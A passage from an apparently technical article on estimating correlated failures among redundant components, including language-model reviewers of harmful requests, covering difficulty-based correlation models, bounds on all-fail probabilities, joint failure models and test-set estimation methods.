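Eckhardt and Lee illustrate the effect with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. If someone picks the condition at random and tosses both coins, each lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.26 instead of 0.25. One coin landing tails makes the second condition more likely, and so makes tails more likely for the other coin, even though the coins do not influence each other.

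The effect is much larger when difficulty varies more. Suppose 10 per cent of demands have difficulty 0.5 and the rest have difficulty 0.01. The average difficulty is p = 0.059 and the variance is 0.0216, so rho = 0.0216 / 0.0555, or about 0.39. Both components fail on 2.5 per cent of demands, about seven times the 0.35 per cent that independence predicts. If one component fails, there is an 85 per cent chance that the demand was a hard one, so the other component has about a 43 per cent chance of failing too.

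The correlation comes from variation in difficulty, not from its level. If every demand had difficulty 0.3, the components would fail often but independently. Eckhardt and Lee prove that failures are independent only if difficulty is constant across all demands that occur in practice, which they think unlikely in most applications. They give a hypothetical population of programs in which no input causes more than one program in ten to fail, and about 99 per cent of inputs cause no failures. Each program fails on about two inputs in 10,000. The formula gives a rho of only 0.03 for this population, but two programs would fail together about 145 times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

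*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* gives a recent example, using 48 programs written by AI agents. At least two programs failed on the same test case in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. The researchers traced many of these shared failures to parts of the specification that were particularly hard or ambiguous.

Eckhardt and Lee's formula describes the average over many pairs of components, but a test measures one pair. Two programs may fail on entirely different inputs even if the process that produced them yields positive correlation on average. The formula applies more directly to repeated runs of one language model, which can answer the same question differently each time. Difficulty is then the chance that a run fails on a given task, and rho is the share of the variation in success and failure that comes from differences between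 tasks. Bhardwaj and colleagues' coefficient of 0.916 for two instances of one model would mean that the model nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails on a given task, provided the runs are independent of each other.

Because rho depends on how difficulty varies, it changes with the mix of demands. In the example with rho = 0.39, reducing the share of hard demands from 10 per cent to 1 per cent lowers rho to 0.16. A test made up only of the hard demands would give a rho of zero, although both components would fail together on a quarter of them. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, make the same point about reliability in general, that test results predict failures in use only if the test selects demands as they would arise in use.

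### Different development methods

Eckhardt and Lee assume that the same process produces both components, so the same demands are hard for both. Littlewood and Miller (1989) drop this assumption. With two different processes, a demand can have one difficulty for A and another for B, and the joint failure probability becomes

q = pA × pB + Cov(difficulty for A, difficulty for B).

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. Suppose a tenth of demands have difficulty 0.5 for A and 0.01 for B, another tenth have these values reversed, and the rest have difficulty 0.01 for both. Each component still fails on 5.9 per cent of demands, but both fail together on only 0.11 per cent, compared with 0.35 per cent under independence and 2.5 per cent when the same demands were hard for both. Rho is −0.04, close to the lowest possible value at this failure probability, −0.06.

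Littlewood, in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, extends the same result to hardware whose failure probability varies with its surroundings.

The result shows what a developer should aim for, but not how to achieve it. Littlewood and Miller treat a development method as a series of decisions and show that forcing teams to decide differently is likely to make their programs behave differently. Salako and Strigini's *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?* (2013) cautions that two processes always differ, and that this alone is no reason to expect an especially low joint failure probability. For that, the processes must differ in ways that make one component's hard demands easier for the other.

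Salako and Strigini also consider developments that are not fully isolated. Events that affect both components, such as a correction to their shared specification, can make them more likely to fail together even on a given demand. Suppose each of two components fails on a particular request with probability 0.1 if the specification is clear and 0.5 if it is unclear, and the two cases are equally likely. Each component then fails with probability 0.3 overall, but both fail with probability (0.01 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.13, compared with 0.09 under independence. A measured rho combines this correlation with the correlation from varying difficulty, and the four counts cannot separate them.

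A change that raises rho can still make joint failures less frequent. Suppose two components each fail on 5 per cent of demands with rho = 0.1, so that they fail together on 0.73 per cent. The developers then discuss an unclear requirement, which cuts each failure probability to 1 per cent but raises rho to 0.4. The components now fail together on 0.41 per cent of demands. Salako and Strigini argue for this reason that complete isolation between developers is not always best.

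### Whether shared difficulty counts as sameness

Researchers disagree about whether correlation that comes from difficult questions is evidence that models are alike. Kim et al. and Goel et al. both report that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Both baselines account for chance agreement, and Goel et al.'s also accounts for each model's accuracy, but neither accounts for differences in question difficulty. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) argues that such findings depend on how the analyst expects independent models to behave.

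To test this, Jo and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing. It gives each model an ability and each question a difficulty, along with a measure of how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. From these it predicts each model's chance of answering correctly. Jo and colleagues subtracted the predictions from the actual results and measured the correlation in what remained. They did this for 72 models on one set of questions and 451 models on another. (They treated each answer option as a separate item, so that the method could take account of which wrong answer a model chose.)

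When the predictions did not account for question difficulty, the models' results were strongly correlated. Accounting for difficulty made the remaining correlation much smaller, and some strongly positive values became slightly negative. One interpretation is that the models are less alike than earlier work suggested, and that they mostly succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones.

But the method learns which questions are hard from the models themselves. If the same material is missing from all the models' training data, they will all fail the questions that depend on it, and the method will classify those questions as hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the remaining correlations were little more than noise. The correlations appeared as they added models from other companies, because some questions that OpenAI's models found hard were easier for others. In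 a similar experiment with models that predict people's incomes, random forests also looked unrelated until the analysis included other types of model.

A flexible enough baseline can explain away any correlation between models' failures. Jo and colleagues prove that for any pattern of joint failures, some set of hidden factors makes the models independent once those factors are taken into account. Their proof uses a hidden factor that records which models succeed on each question. Accounting for this factor removes all the correlation without explaining why the models fail together. Jo and colleagues conclude that analysts should choose the baseline on theoretical grounds and check whether their results hold under other reasonable choices.

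Some similarity remained in the larger set of models. When Jo and colleagues allowed for two kinds of ability instead of one, the models fell into two groups, which seemed to reflect developer and model family rather than relative strength in different subjects. For the smaller set, the researchers could not tell whether the models were independent or the sample was too uniform to show the dependence.

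Failure records alone cannot show whether models fail together because a question is inherently hard or because every tested model has the same weakness. Eckhardt and Lee's model doesn't separate these explanations either. Salako and Strigini point out that a demand can count as difficult in that model because developers acquired the same blind spot from similar schools and reference books, even if they never communicated.

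An assessor calculating a system's failure probability can use the unadjusted coefficient without settling the dispute, because the harm when both models fail is the same whether the demand was hard or the models shared a flaw. In the example where a tenth of demands have difficulty 0.5, the models fail independently within the hard demands and within the easy ones, so the coefficient adjusted for difficulty is zero. With a coefficient of zero, the formula gives a joint failure probability of 0.35 per cent, but the true figure is 2.5 per cent. To get the correct figure using the adjusted coefficient, the assessor would have to calculate the joint failure probability separately for hard and easy demands and then take their weighted average.

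The adjusted coefficient is more useful for finding causes, such as whether replacing B would reduce the shared failures. If little correlation remains after adjusting for difficulty, most similar models probably fail on the same faults as A and B. The company would then gain more from improving its fault reports or sending the hard cases to an engineer. If a lot remains, A and B probably share something that the other models lack, such as a base model, and replacing one of them is more promising. But the company has to estimate difficulty from a varied group of models. If it uses only close relatives of A and B, the adjustment will count their shared weakness as difficulty and hide the cause.

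## Three or more components

With three components, the failure probabilities and pairwise coefficients leave one quantity open: the all-fail probability, which is the chance that every component fails on the same demand. Suppose the company with the database agents tests three reviewers on 1,000 harmful deletion requests. Each reviewer wrongly approves 100 of them, and each pair shares 37 wrong approvals. The failure probability p is then 0.1, the joint failure probability q is 0.037, and rho is (0.037 − 0.01) / 0.09 = 0.3 for every pair. Two very different sets of results fit this description:

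| Requests on which | Shared failures spread out | Shared failures concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| all three reviewers fail | 0 | 37 |
| exactly two fail | 111 | 0 |
| exactly one fails | 78 | 189 |
| none fails | 811 | 774 |

If a single rejection stops a deletion, the system lets through no harmful requests in the first case and 37 in the second. If the majority decides, it lets through 111 in the first case and 37 in the second. Someone who has only the pairwise results cannot tell which case applies.

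### The possible range

These two cases are the extremes. To see why, let t be the all-fail probability. Reviewers A and B fail together with probability q, which includes the requests where C fails too, so the probability that only A and B fail is q − t. The same holds for the other two pairs. A's failure probability, p, covers the requests where A fails alone, with B only, with C only, and with both. A therefore fails alone with probability

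p − 2(q − t) − t = p − 2q + t.

The probability that no reviewer fails is whatever remains, 1 − 3p + 3q − t.

Any value of t is possible as long as none of these probabilities is negative. So t must be at least 0 and at least 2q − p, and at most q and at most 1 − 3p + 3q. In the example, q is 0.037, 2q − p is −0.026 and 1 − 3p + 3q is 0.811, so t can be anywhere from 0 to 0.037.

A two-out-of-three vote fails if exactly two reviewers fail or all three do. Assuming the voting program itself works, the probability is

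3(q − t) + t = 3q − 2t,

which runs from 0.111 when t = 0 down to 0.037 when t = 0.037. Independent reviewers would give 0.028 for the vote and 0.001 for all three failing. The correlation therefore makes the vote worse than independence whatever the value of t. It need not make a triple failure more likely.

Li proves the general version of this result, in which the components may have different failure probabilities and each pair its own overlap. The all-fail probability can then be no larger than the smallest of the three joint failure probabilities. It can be no smaller than the sum of any one component's two overlaps minus that component's failure probability. (The limits at zero and at the probability that no component fails still apply.)

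The general version matters when two of the reviewers are closely related. Suppose A and B share a base model and fail together on 8 per cent of requests, while C fails together with each of them on 3 per cent. Each reviewer still fails on 10 per cent of requests (p = 0.1). A's overlaps with B and C add up to 11 per cent, which is 1 point more than A's failure rate, so all three reviewers must fail together on at least 1 per cent of requests. They can fail together on at most 3 per cent, the smallest pairwise overlap. Averaging the three overlaps first would give a range of 0 to 4.7 per cent, which is too wide at both ends. An assessor should keep the pairs separate unless their overlaps are nearly equal.

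Positive pairwise coefficients do not guarantee that triple failures are more common than under independence. In Li's example, p = 0.5 and rho = 0.08 for every pair. All three components fail on 4 per cent of demands in one version and 27 per cent in another, compared with 12.5 per cent under independence. Li rules out the lower figure with a stronger condition called association, under which any two quantities that rise with the number of failures must be positively correlated.

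The range is narrow only when the correlation is strong. At p = 0.1 and rho = 0.9, the all-fail probability must lie between 0.082 and 0.091. At the same p but with rho below about 0.44, an all-fail probability of zero is consistent with the pairwise results. Adding components doesn't narrow the range, which is still 0 to 0.037 with ten reviewers at p = 0.1 and rho = 0.3.

In *CO · FAILURE* (2026), a web summary of a paper from June 2026, Chen notes that the all-fail probability of a pool of language models can change even when every pairwise statistic is held fixed. Chen calls this probability beta (unrelated to the beta factor). It matters beyond one-out-of-N systems because it limits the accuracy of any router, vote or other method that returns one model's answer, since no such method can be right when every model is wrong. Chen does not claim that the underlying mathematics is new; it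 belongs to the classical theory of joint distributions with given margins.

Three components may not be independent as a group even if the correlation matrix shows rho = 0 for every pair. Suppose each component fails with p = 0.5 and every pair is independent. The three never all fail together if exactly two fail on three quarters of demands and none fails on the rest. But they could also all fail together on a quarter of demands, if exactly one fails on the other three quarters.

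### Four joint models

To get a single figure rather than a range, an assessor has to assume a joint model, which is a probability distribution over all combinations of component failures. Four models are common or easy to use, and each can reproduce p = 0.1 and rho = 0.3.

All four models can be described in terms of the difficulty of each demand. Components fail independently for a given difficulty, so the probability that all N fail is the average of the Nth power of the difficulty. *Machine learning techniques in joint default assessment* (2022) uses the same structure for borrowers who default on loans. The failure probability and rho determine only the average difficulty and the average of its square, so they leave the shape of the distribution open, and the four models assume different shapes.

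**The weighted average of the two limits.** This model extends the two-component formula in the obvious way. On a fraction rho of demands, all the components act as copies of one another, and on the rest they fail independently. The all-fail probability for N components is

(1 − rho) × p^N + rho × p.

For three reviewers, this gives 0.7 × 0.001 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.0307. For the vote, it gives 0.7 × 0.028 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.0496. The model assumes that every reviewer fails on 3 per cent of requests, none fails on 27 per cent, and the remaining 70 per cent each have difficulty 0.1. This is exactly true if, for example, the reviewers sometimes reuse a stored verdict from one of them. Otherwise, the assumption is useful mainly because it makes the arithmetic easy.

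**The beta-factor model.** As before, a shared cause fails every component at once and all other failures are independent. Solving the earlier conversion formula for beta gives

beta = rho / (1 − p + rho × p) = 0.3 / 0.93 = 0.323.

The shared cause therefore affects beta × p = 3.23 per cent of requests. On the others, each reviewer fails independently with probability 0.07, which brings its overall failure probability to 0.1. The probability that all three fail is 0.0323 + 0.9677 × 0.07³ = 0.0326, and the vote fails with probability 3 × 0.037 − 2 × 0.0326 = 0.0458.

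This model assumes that the shared cause always makes every component fail. Reliability engineers have other models that relax this assumption, such as the binomial failure rate model, which Lagos and Ávila mention. In that model, a shock hits the whole group, but each component has only some chance of failing. Lagos and Ávila's experiments use 31 failure models calibrated to the same pairwise beta factor, which gives some idea of how much a pairwise number leaves undetermined.

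**The beta-binomial model.** Here no single event is responsible. Difficulty varies smoothly from one demand to the next and follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Two parameters, a and b, set the shape. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026), which applies the model to votes among several reasoning attempts, derives them from p and the pairwise correlation:

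a = p(1 − rho) / rho and b = (1 − p)(1 − rho) / rho.

In the example, a = 0.233 and b = 2.1, so most requests are very easy and a few are hard. About 4.5 per cent have a difficulty above one half.

The all-fail probability is a product with one factor for each component:

a/(a + b) × (a + 1)/(a + b + 1) × (a + 2)/(a + b + 2) × …

Each factor is the chance that the next component fails if all the previous ones have failed. For the three reviewers, the factors are 0.1, 0.37 and 0.515, so all three fail together with probability 0.0191. The vote fails with probability 0.111 − 0.0381 = 0.0729.

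*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) tested how well the beta-binomial model suits language models. It fitted the model to repeated judgments, compared it with a plain binomial model, which treats the judgments as independent, and checked both against human labels that neither model had used. The binomial model underestimated the overall error rate in all 42 settings, by a median of 0.310. The beta-binomial model underestimated it in 26 settings, and its median error was 0.131. These results clearly support allowing for correlation. They are weaker support for the beta distribution in particular, because a model that assumes independence is easy to improve on and the beta-binomial model still underestimated the error rate in most settings.

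**The one-factor Gaussian copula.** A copula joins separate probabilities into a joint distribution, and this one does so with normal variables. It extends the latent correlation to more than two components, and the threshold for failure is 1.28 when p = 0.1. Each component's hidden variable is the sum of a factor shared by all components and a part specific to that component:

hidden variable = √r × shared factor + √(1 − r) × own part,

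where both parts follow a standard normal distribution and r is the latent correlation.

If the shared factor has the value z on some request, each reviewer fails on it with probability

Φ((√r × z − 1.28) / √(1 − r)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) uses an equivalent formula for the errors of language models. To match rho = 0.3, r has to be about 0.57. Each reviewer then fails with probability 0.025 on an average request (z = 0) and 0.64 on one where z = 2. Averaging the cube of this probability over all values of z gives an all-fail probability of 0.0199, and so a vote failure probability of 0.0712.

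The Gaussian model is the easiest of the four to extend to unequal components, because each component can have its own threshold and each pair its own latent correlation. Estimating all those correlations can be difficult, however. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) estimated them separately for good and bad items, but had to leave some pairs blank because a model that votes almost the same way on everything provides too little variation for a stable estimate.

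### Why the models disagree

All the models in the table below except the independent one have p = 0.1 and rho = 0.3, so testing two components at a time could not distinguish these models from each other.

| Joint model | All three fail | Two-out-of-three vote fails | All ten fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 0.001 | 0.028 | 0.0000000001 |
| Weighted average | 0.0307 | 0.0496 | 0.0300 |
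| Beta factor | 0.0326 | 0.0458 | 0.0323 |
| Beta-binomial | 0.0191 | 0.0729 | 0.0021 |
| One-factor Gaussian | 0.0199 | 0.0712 | 0.0031 |
| Possible range | 0 to 0.037 | 0.037 to 0.111 | 0 to 0.037 |

The models rank in opposite orders in the two columns. The beta-factor model gives the highest probability that all three reviewers fail and the lowest probability that the vote fails. This follows from the formula 3q − 2t. The pairwise results fix the total number of shared failures, counted pair by pair, at 111 per 1,000 requests. A request that defeats all three reviewers counts as three of these (A and B, A and C, B and C), and a request that defeats only two counts as one. The vote fails once in either case, so it fails less often when the shared failures are concentrated on a few requests, whereas a system in which one rejection is enough fails less often when they are spread out.

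No model is therefore cautious for both systems. An engineer who chooses the beta-factor model because it gives the highest all-fail probability, and then applies it to a voting system, gets a failure probability about a third lower than the beta-binomial model would give.

With ten reviewers, the models' estimates differ much more. The weighted average and the beta-factor model both stay at about 0.03, while the beta-binomial model falls to 0.0021. The gap comes from the hardest requests. Raising difficulty to a high power shrinks it towards zero unless it is exactly 1. The weighted average and the beta-factor model both include requests with a difficulty of exactly 1, which set a floor that extra reviewers cannot lower. In the beta-binomial and Gaussian models, difficulty can come close to 1 but never reaches it, so the next reviewer always has some chance of catching the request.

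The models also differ in how likely each successive reviewer is to fail once all the earlier ones have failed. *Correlation Structures of Correlated Binomial Models and Implied Default Distribution*, another work on credit risk, describes joint models by how this conditional probability changes as failures accumulate. If one reviewer has failed, the second fails with probability 0.37 in every model with rho = 0.3. If two have failed, the third fails with probability 0.88 in the beta-factor model and 0.52 in the beta-binomial model. If nine have failed, the tenth fails with probability close to 1 in the beta-factor model and 0.81 in the beta-binomial model. Even in the beta-binomial model, the probability that all reviewers fail falls far more slowly than it would if they failed independently, and a hundred reviewers would all fail on about two requests in 100,000.

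The all-fail probability has a floor only if the shared cause always makes every reviewer fail. Suppose the cause occurs on 4.05 per cent of requests but fails each reviewer with probability 0.9 instead of 1, and each reviewer fails on 6.6 per cent of the other requests. This again gives p = 0.1 and rho = 0.3. The all-fail probability for three reviewers is 0.0298, close to the beta-factor model's 0.0326. For ten it is 0.014, less than half the beta-factor figure, and it keeps falling as the company adds reviewers. Records from three components would barely distinguish these models, so extrapolating to ten is risky even with good data.

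In all four models, the failure probability of a majority vote levels off above zero as voters are added. A very large panel fails on nearly every request with a difficulty above one half and on almost none with a difficulty below it. Its failure probability is 0.030 in the weighted average, 0.032 in the beta-factor model, and about 0.045 in the other two. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* proves that the limit for the Gaussian model is Φ(−1.28 / √r) in this case. This limit rises to 0.1, the failure probability of a single reviewer, as r approaches 1.

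Real panels can also have a low all-fail probability and a much higher vote failure rate. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one model answered correctly on all but 1.6 per cent of questions. A majority vote of 15 models was wrong on 15.7 per cent, compared with 9.5 per cent for the best single model. On average, 87 per cent of the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option. The researchers attribute the result to correlated errors, but unequal ability could also contribute, because a simple vote lets several weak models outvote a strong one. Guessing may also lower the 1.6 per cent figure, since some model in a large panel will often guess correctly on a multiple-choice test.

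Chen's other main proposition assumes that some event defeats every model in a pool with a fixed probability and that the models otherwise fail independently, which is the beta-factor model under another name. If an assessor fits a one-factor Gaussian copula to the pairwise results, the fitted model gives the correct joint failure probability for two components, because it was fitted to match that probability, but it underestimates the probability that all fail when there are more. In the table, the true value is 1.6 times the Gaussian one for three reviewers and about ten times for ten. The ratio increases without limit as the pool grows, because the true value stays above the probability of the shared event while the Gaussian value falls towards zero.

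The proposition shows that a good fit to every pair is no evidence against a shared cause. It does not show whether such events occur. Chen first reported evidence of them in a large pool of language models and later traced the cases on the main benchmark to evaluation errors, but the proposition does not depend on those data.

### Entering rho as the latent correlation

The Gaussian model takes a latent correlation as input, which is easy to confuse with the failure correlation rho. Both are correlations between the same two components, and papers do not use the symbols consistently. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, for instance, uses rho for the latent correlation.

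The mistake makes the components look much safer than they are. At p = 0.1, a latent correlation of 0.3 corresponds to a rho of only about 0.13, which gives a joint failure probability for a pair of 0.022 instead of the measured 0.037. The relative error grows with the number of components. For three reviewers, the calculated probability that all fail is 0.007 instead of 0.020, and for ten it is roughly 0.0001 instead of 0.003.

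This error is larger when failures are rarer. If each reviewer fails on 1 per cent of requests and rho is still 0.3, the correct latent correlation is about 0.74. Using 0.3 as the latent correlation gives a joint failure probability of 0.00056, compared with the measured 0.0031.

The same mistake can produce false evidence of a shared cause. Suppose the one-factor Gaussian model with r = 0.57 is exactly right for ten reviewers, and the company finds that all ten fail together on about 0.3 per cent of requests. An analyst who has entered 0.3 as the latent correlation will see this happen over twenty times as often as the model predicts, and may conclude that some hidden event is causing every reviewer to fail. Before using a Gaussian model for a larger group, the analyst should calculate the joint failure probability it gives for two components and compare this with the measured q. If the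 two differ, the latent correlation is wrong.

### Choosing a model

The assessor should choose a model based on what they think makes the components fail together. If the reviewers all read the same monitoring feed or follow the same written policy, an error there may cause them all to fail, and the beta-factor model fits. The model with a less reliable shared cause is better if some reviewers might notice that the feed is stale. If the reviewers have separate evidence and the main worry is that some requests are subtler than others, difficulty probably varies by degrees. In that case, the beta-binomial model suits repeated runs of one language model or reviewers of similar quality, and the Gaussian model suits a mixed group.

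Many systems have both kinds of cause. Three reviewers can find the same requests hard and also depend on the same feed. The pairwise coefficient cannot show how much of the overlap in their failures comes from each cause, so the assessor needs other evidence, such as a map of what the reviewers share or an analysis of the requests that several of them failed on.

Because the choice rests on judgement, the assessor should also report the range. *Model Risk in Credit Risk* (2019) does this for loans by describing every joint model for interchangeable borrowers with a given default probability and correlation, then deriving limits on the resulting risk. For three reviewers, the full range of the all-fail probability is 0 to 0.037, which may be too wide to help with a decision. The range is narrower if the assessor assumes that the reviewers fail independently once the difficulty of a request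 is known. The all-fail probability then lies between q²/p, which is 0.0137, and the beta-factor model's 0.0326, and the probability that the vote fails lies between 0.0458 and 0.0836.

The probability that all three fail is at its lower limit when 27 per cent of requests have difficulty 0.37 and the rest never cause a failure. For ten reviewers, the same assumption allows the probability that all fail to be anything from about 0.00001 to 0.0323, so it narrows the range much less for large groups than for small ones. The assumption is also unsafe if the company has trained its reviewers to specialise, because a request that is hard for one may then be easy for another.

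*Machine learning techniques in joint default assessment* found that p and rho mattered most for the total number of defaults, except at the extreme percentiles. The same is likely true of AI components. Pairwise data can support a reasonable estimate of how often a few reviewers in a large panel fail together, but the choice of statistical model matters most in the extreme case, where all of them fail.

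The assessor can often avoid the choice. If the company ran all three reviewers on the same requests, the record that yields the pairwise coefficients also shows how often all three failed. If they all failed on 30 of the 1,000 requests, t is estimated at 0.03 and the vote's failure probability at 0.111 − 0.06 = 0.051, without a joint model. Li found a similar advantage when bounding the chance that at least one stage of a two-stage security agent fails. In all 12 configurations tested, counting those failures directly gave a tighter bound than combining separate bounds for each stage and their overlap.

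A direct count applies only to the group that the company tested. If the company adds a fourth reviewer, all four cannot fail together more often than the first three did, but the old record doesn't show how much the fourth will help. The company can measure that by running the new reviewer on the 30 requests on which the first three all failed.

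## Estimating the coefficient from a shared test set

An assessor who wants to estimate rho needs a record of how both components did on the same demands. For the company with the database agents, the work goes in this order:

1. Decide what counts as a failure, including what to do with a reviewer that times out, refuses to answer or has its reply cut off.
2. Draw the demands from the mix that the system will meet in use.
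3. Run every component on every demand.
4. Grade the results.
5. Count the demands on which both components failed, only A failed, only B failed and neither failed.
6. Calculate rho from the four counts, with an interval for sampling error.
7. Repeat the calculation within strata, which are groups of similar demands, such as the requests that arrive during an outage.
8. Read the shared failures by hand.

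### Collecting the results

Whether a result counts as a failure should depend on what the system does with it. If the company's software treats a time-out as a rejection, a reviewer's time-out is a success on a harmful request and a failure on a legitimate one. Harmful and legitimate requests need separate tables, since each kind of error has its own coefficient.

Ready-made test sets rarely have the same mix of demands as a working system, and researchers often change the mix on purpose. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, began with 1,651 contest-style programming problems and kept 224. They removed 824 as too difficult, 342 as too easy, 255 because the solutions were too short, and six because they allowed several valid outputs. They also discarded the 41 per cent of generated programs that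 failed a few basic tests. These choices suit a study of how programs fail, since a problem that nearly every program solves provides little evidence about failure. But a rho calculated across the remaining problems would not apply to the original collection, because removing the easiest and hardest demands reduces the variation in difficulty, which usually lowers rho.

Missing results can also distort the estimate. If a model tends to return nothing on the hardest questions, dropping those questions removes many of the shared failures. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SuperGPQA* page records right and wrong answers for 49 language models on 26,529 multiple-choice questions, and keeps wrong answers separate from unobserved ones. An assessor could use this record to calculate rho for any pair of these models, though only for exam questions.

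### The interval

In the earlier test of two reviewers on 10,000 harmful requests, each reviewer failed 100 times and they shared 20 failures, so rho was about 0.19. Another 10,000 requests would give a somewhat different value, and the usual way to estimate how different is to use the bootstrap. The analyst draws 10,000 requests at random from the original 10,000, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. The analyst then recalculates rho, repeats this a few thousand times, and takes the range containing the middle 95 per cent of the values. Here the range runs from about 0.12 to 0.27.

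To get an interval for the coefficient, the analyst has to resample whole requests, keeping A's and B's results on each request together. Resampling their results separately would remove the correlation between them and give values centred on zero. With three or more reviewers, all the results on a request stay together, and the same resamples provide intervals for every pair's coefficient and for the probability that all reviewers fail. The analyst should also draw near-copies, such as ten wordings of one request, all together or not at all, because a reviewer that fails on one wording will probably fail on the others.

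The bootstrap is unreliable when shared failures are very rare. If the reviewers had no shared failures in the original test, no resample will have any either, so every recalculated rho is zero or slightly negative. The result looks like strong evidence of independence, even if the test was too small to establish it.

If one of the reviewers never failed, rho is undefined. That reviewer's results are all zeros, so their standard deviation is zero and the formula divides zero by zero. Some software returns an error and some returns a blank. Replacing the blank with zero would be a mistake, because a reviewer with a perfect record on 1,000 requests could still have a failure probability of up to about 0.3 per cent, and the record contains no information about whether those failures would coincide with the other reviewer's. The same problem can occur in the bootstrap. If A failed on only three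 requests, about 5 per cent of the resamples will contain none of them and will have no rho.

### Testing the overlap against chance

Many studies ask first whether two components share more failures than chance would produce. Nogueira and colleagues use a test of this kind, adapted from Knight and Leveson's experiment. Suppose component i fails on F_i of T demands and component j fails on F_j of them. If the failures of each fall at random among the demands, the expected number of shared failures is

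E = F_i × F_j / T.

The number of shared failures then follows a hypergeometric distribution, the one that describes how many marked balls a person gets when drawing F_j balls from an urn of T balls, F_i of them marked. Its variance is

Var = F_i × F_j × (T − F_i) × (T − F_j) / (T² × (T − 1)).

The test score, Z, is the observed number of shared failures minus the expected number, divided by the square root of this variance. For the two reviewers, the expected number is 100 × 100 / 10,000 = 1 and the variance is 0.98, so 20 shared failures give a Z of about 19. A Z above about 2 would be hard to attribute to chance.

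A high Z does not mean that rho is high. Substituting the formula for rho into the one for Z gives

Z = rho × √(T − 1),

so Z grows with the size of the test even if the components stay the same. A rho of 0.02 gives a Z of 2 on 10,000 demands and 20 on a million. Nogueira and colleagues report an average Z of 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases, but each problem had ten ordinary tests and about 21 edge cases. Dividing by √(T − 1) gives coefficients of roughly 0.68 and 0.77, so most of the increase in Z comes from the larger number of tests.

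In a small test, a significant result is compatible with almost any positive rho. Suppose two reviewers each fail on ten of 1,000 requests and share two of those failures. Chance alone would produce two or more shared failures in only about 0.4 per cent of such tests. Z is unreliable when the expected number of shared failures is this small, so the analyst should calculate this probability exactly from the hypergeometric distribution. The estimate of rho is 0.19, but values from about 0.01 to 0.7 are consistent with the result, even if the assessor takes the failure probability of 0.01 as known.

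A result that isn't significant is weak evidence too. If rho is really 0.1, the reviewers will share two or more failures in only about 30 per cent of tests this size. One shared failure would not be significant, because independent reviewers would share at least one in about a tenth of such tests.

The test also assumes that a component is equally likely to fail on every demand. Nogueira and colleagues point out that this is untrue in practice because some test cases are harder than others. This variation alone can produce a high Z, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. To reduce the problem, Nogueira and colleagues analysed ordinary test cases and edge cases separately.

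### How many demands a test needs

The precision of the estimate depends mainly on the number of joint failures, which can be small even in a large test. With p = 0.01 and rho = 0.1, the joint failure probability is 0.00109, so an assessor needs about 27,500 demands to expect 30 joint failures. Thirty is enough for a rough estimate. If the assessor already knows p, that count is consistent with a rho between about 0.06 and 0.15.

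The number of demands needed for 30 expected joint failures rises steeply as the components improve:

| Failure probability of each component | rho = 0 | rho = 0.1 | rho = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3,000 | 1,600 | 800 |
| 0.01 | 300,000 | 27,500 | 9,800 |
| 0.001 | 30 million | 297,000 | 100,000 |

The SuperGPQA record has 26,529 questions, which is almost enough to estimate the coefficient when p = 0.01 and rho = 0.1. It is far more than necessary for the models in the record, because the best two each get only about 60 per cent of the questions right and would share about 4,000 failures even if their failures were independent. The coefficient is harder to estimate for components that rarely fail, which are the ones a company would want to rely on.

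Few companies have tens of thousands of harmful requests to test with. Suppose the company has 1,000, both reviewers have p = 0.01, and they never fail together. If the true joint failure probability were 0.003, a test of 1,000 would still show no joint failures about 5 per cent of the time, so the test can rule out values above 0.003 with 95 per cent confidence but not values below it. Putting 0.003 into the formula gives

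rho = (0.003 − 0.0001) / 0.0099 = 0.29.

Finding no joint failures in 1,000 requests is therefore consistent with a rho of up to about 0.29, at which the reviewers would fail together thirty times as often as independent ones. This calculation treats p as known. In practice the company would estimate p from about ten failures per reviewer, so it could be from 0.5 to 1.8 per cent, which makes the limit on rho even less certain.

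This limit comes from the Clopper–Pearson method, which works for any count. The method rules out probabilities that would make the observed count too unlikely. Unlike the bootstrap, it gives a useful upper limit even when the count is zero.

### Repeated runs on one demand

An assessor who is short of demands and runs 100 requests ten times each has still tested 100 demands, not 1,000. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* found strong correlation between repeated judgments of the same item in every setting it examined. The study covered 250 items from one family of benchmarks and seven open-weight models, and it does not claim that the correlation would be equally strong elsewhere.

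If a test runs each request m times and the correlation between runs on the same request is r, a standard correction for the repetition is to divide the total number of results by 1 + (m − 1) × r. With ten runs per request and a correlation of 0.9, the divisor is 9.1, so 1,000 results give about as much information about p as 110 separate requests. The effect on the count of shared failures can be worse, because a single request on which both reviewers always fail appears ten times, and the analyst may mistake it for ten pieces of evidence. The bootstrap has to keep all the runs on one request together.

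Repeated runs let the analyst estimate how likely each reviewer is to fail on a particular request. If reviewer A fails on four of ten runs and reviewer B on five of ten, and the runs are independent, the estimated probability that both fail is 0.4 × 0.5, or 20 per cent. Averaging this figure over all the requests gives a less noisy estimate of the joint failure probability than running each reviewer once. For two instances of the same model, the analyst has to pair each run with a different run, so four failures in ten give a joint probability of (4 × 3) / (10 × 9), or 13 per cent. Squaring 0.4 would give 16 per cent, because it also pairs each run with itself.

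### Errors in grading

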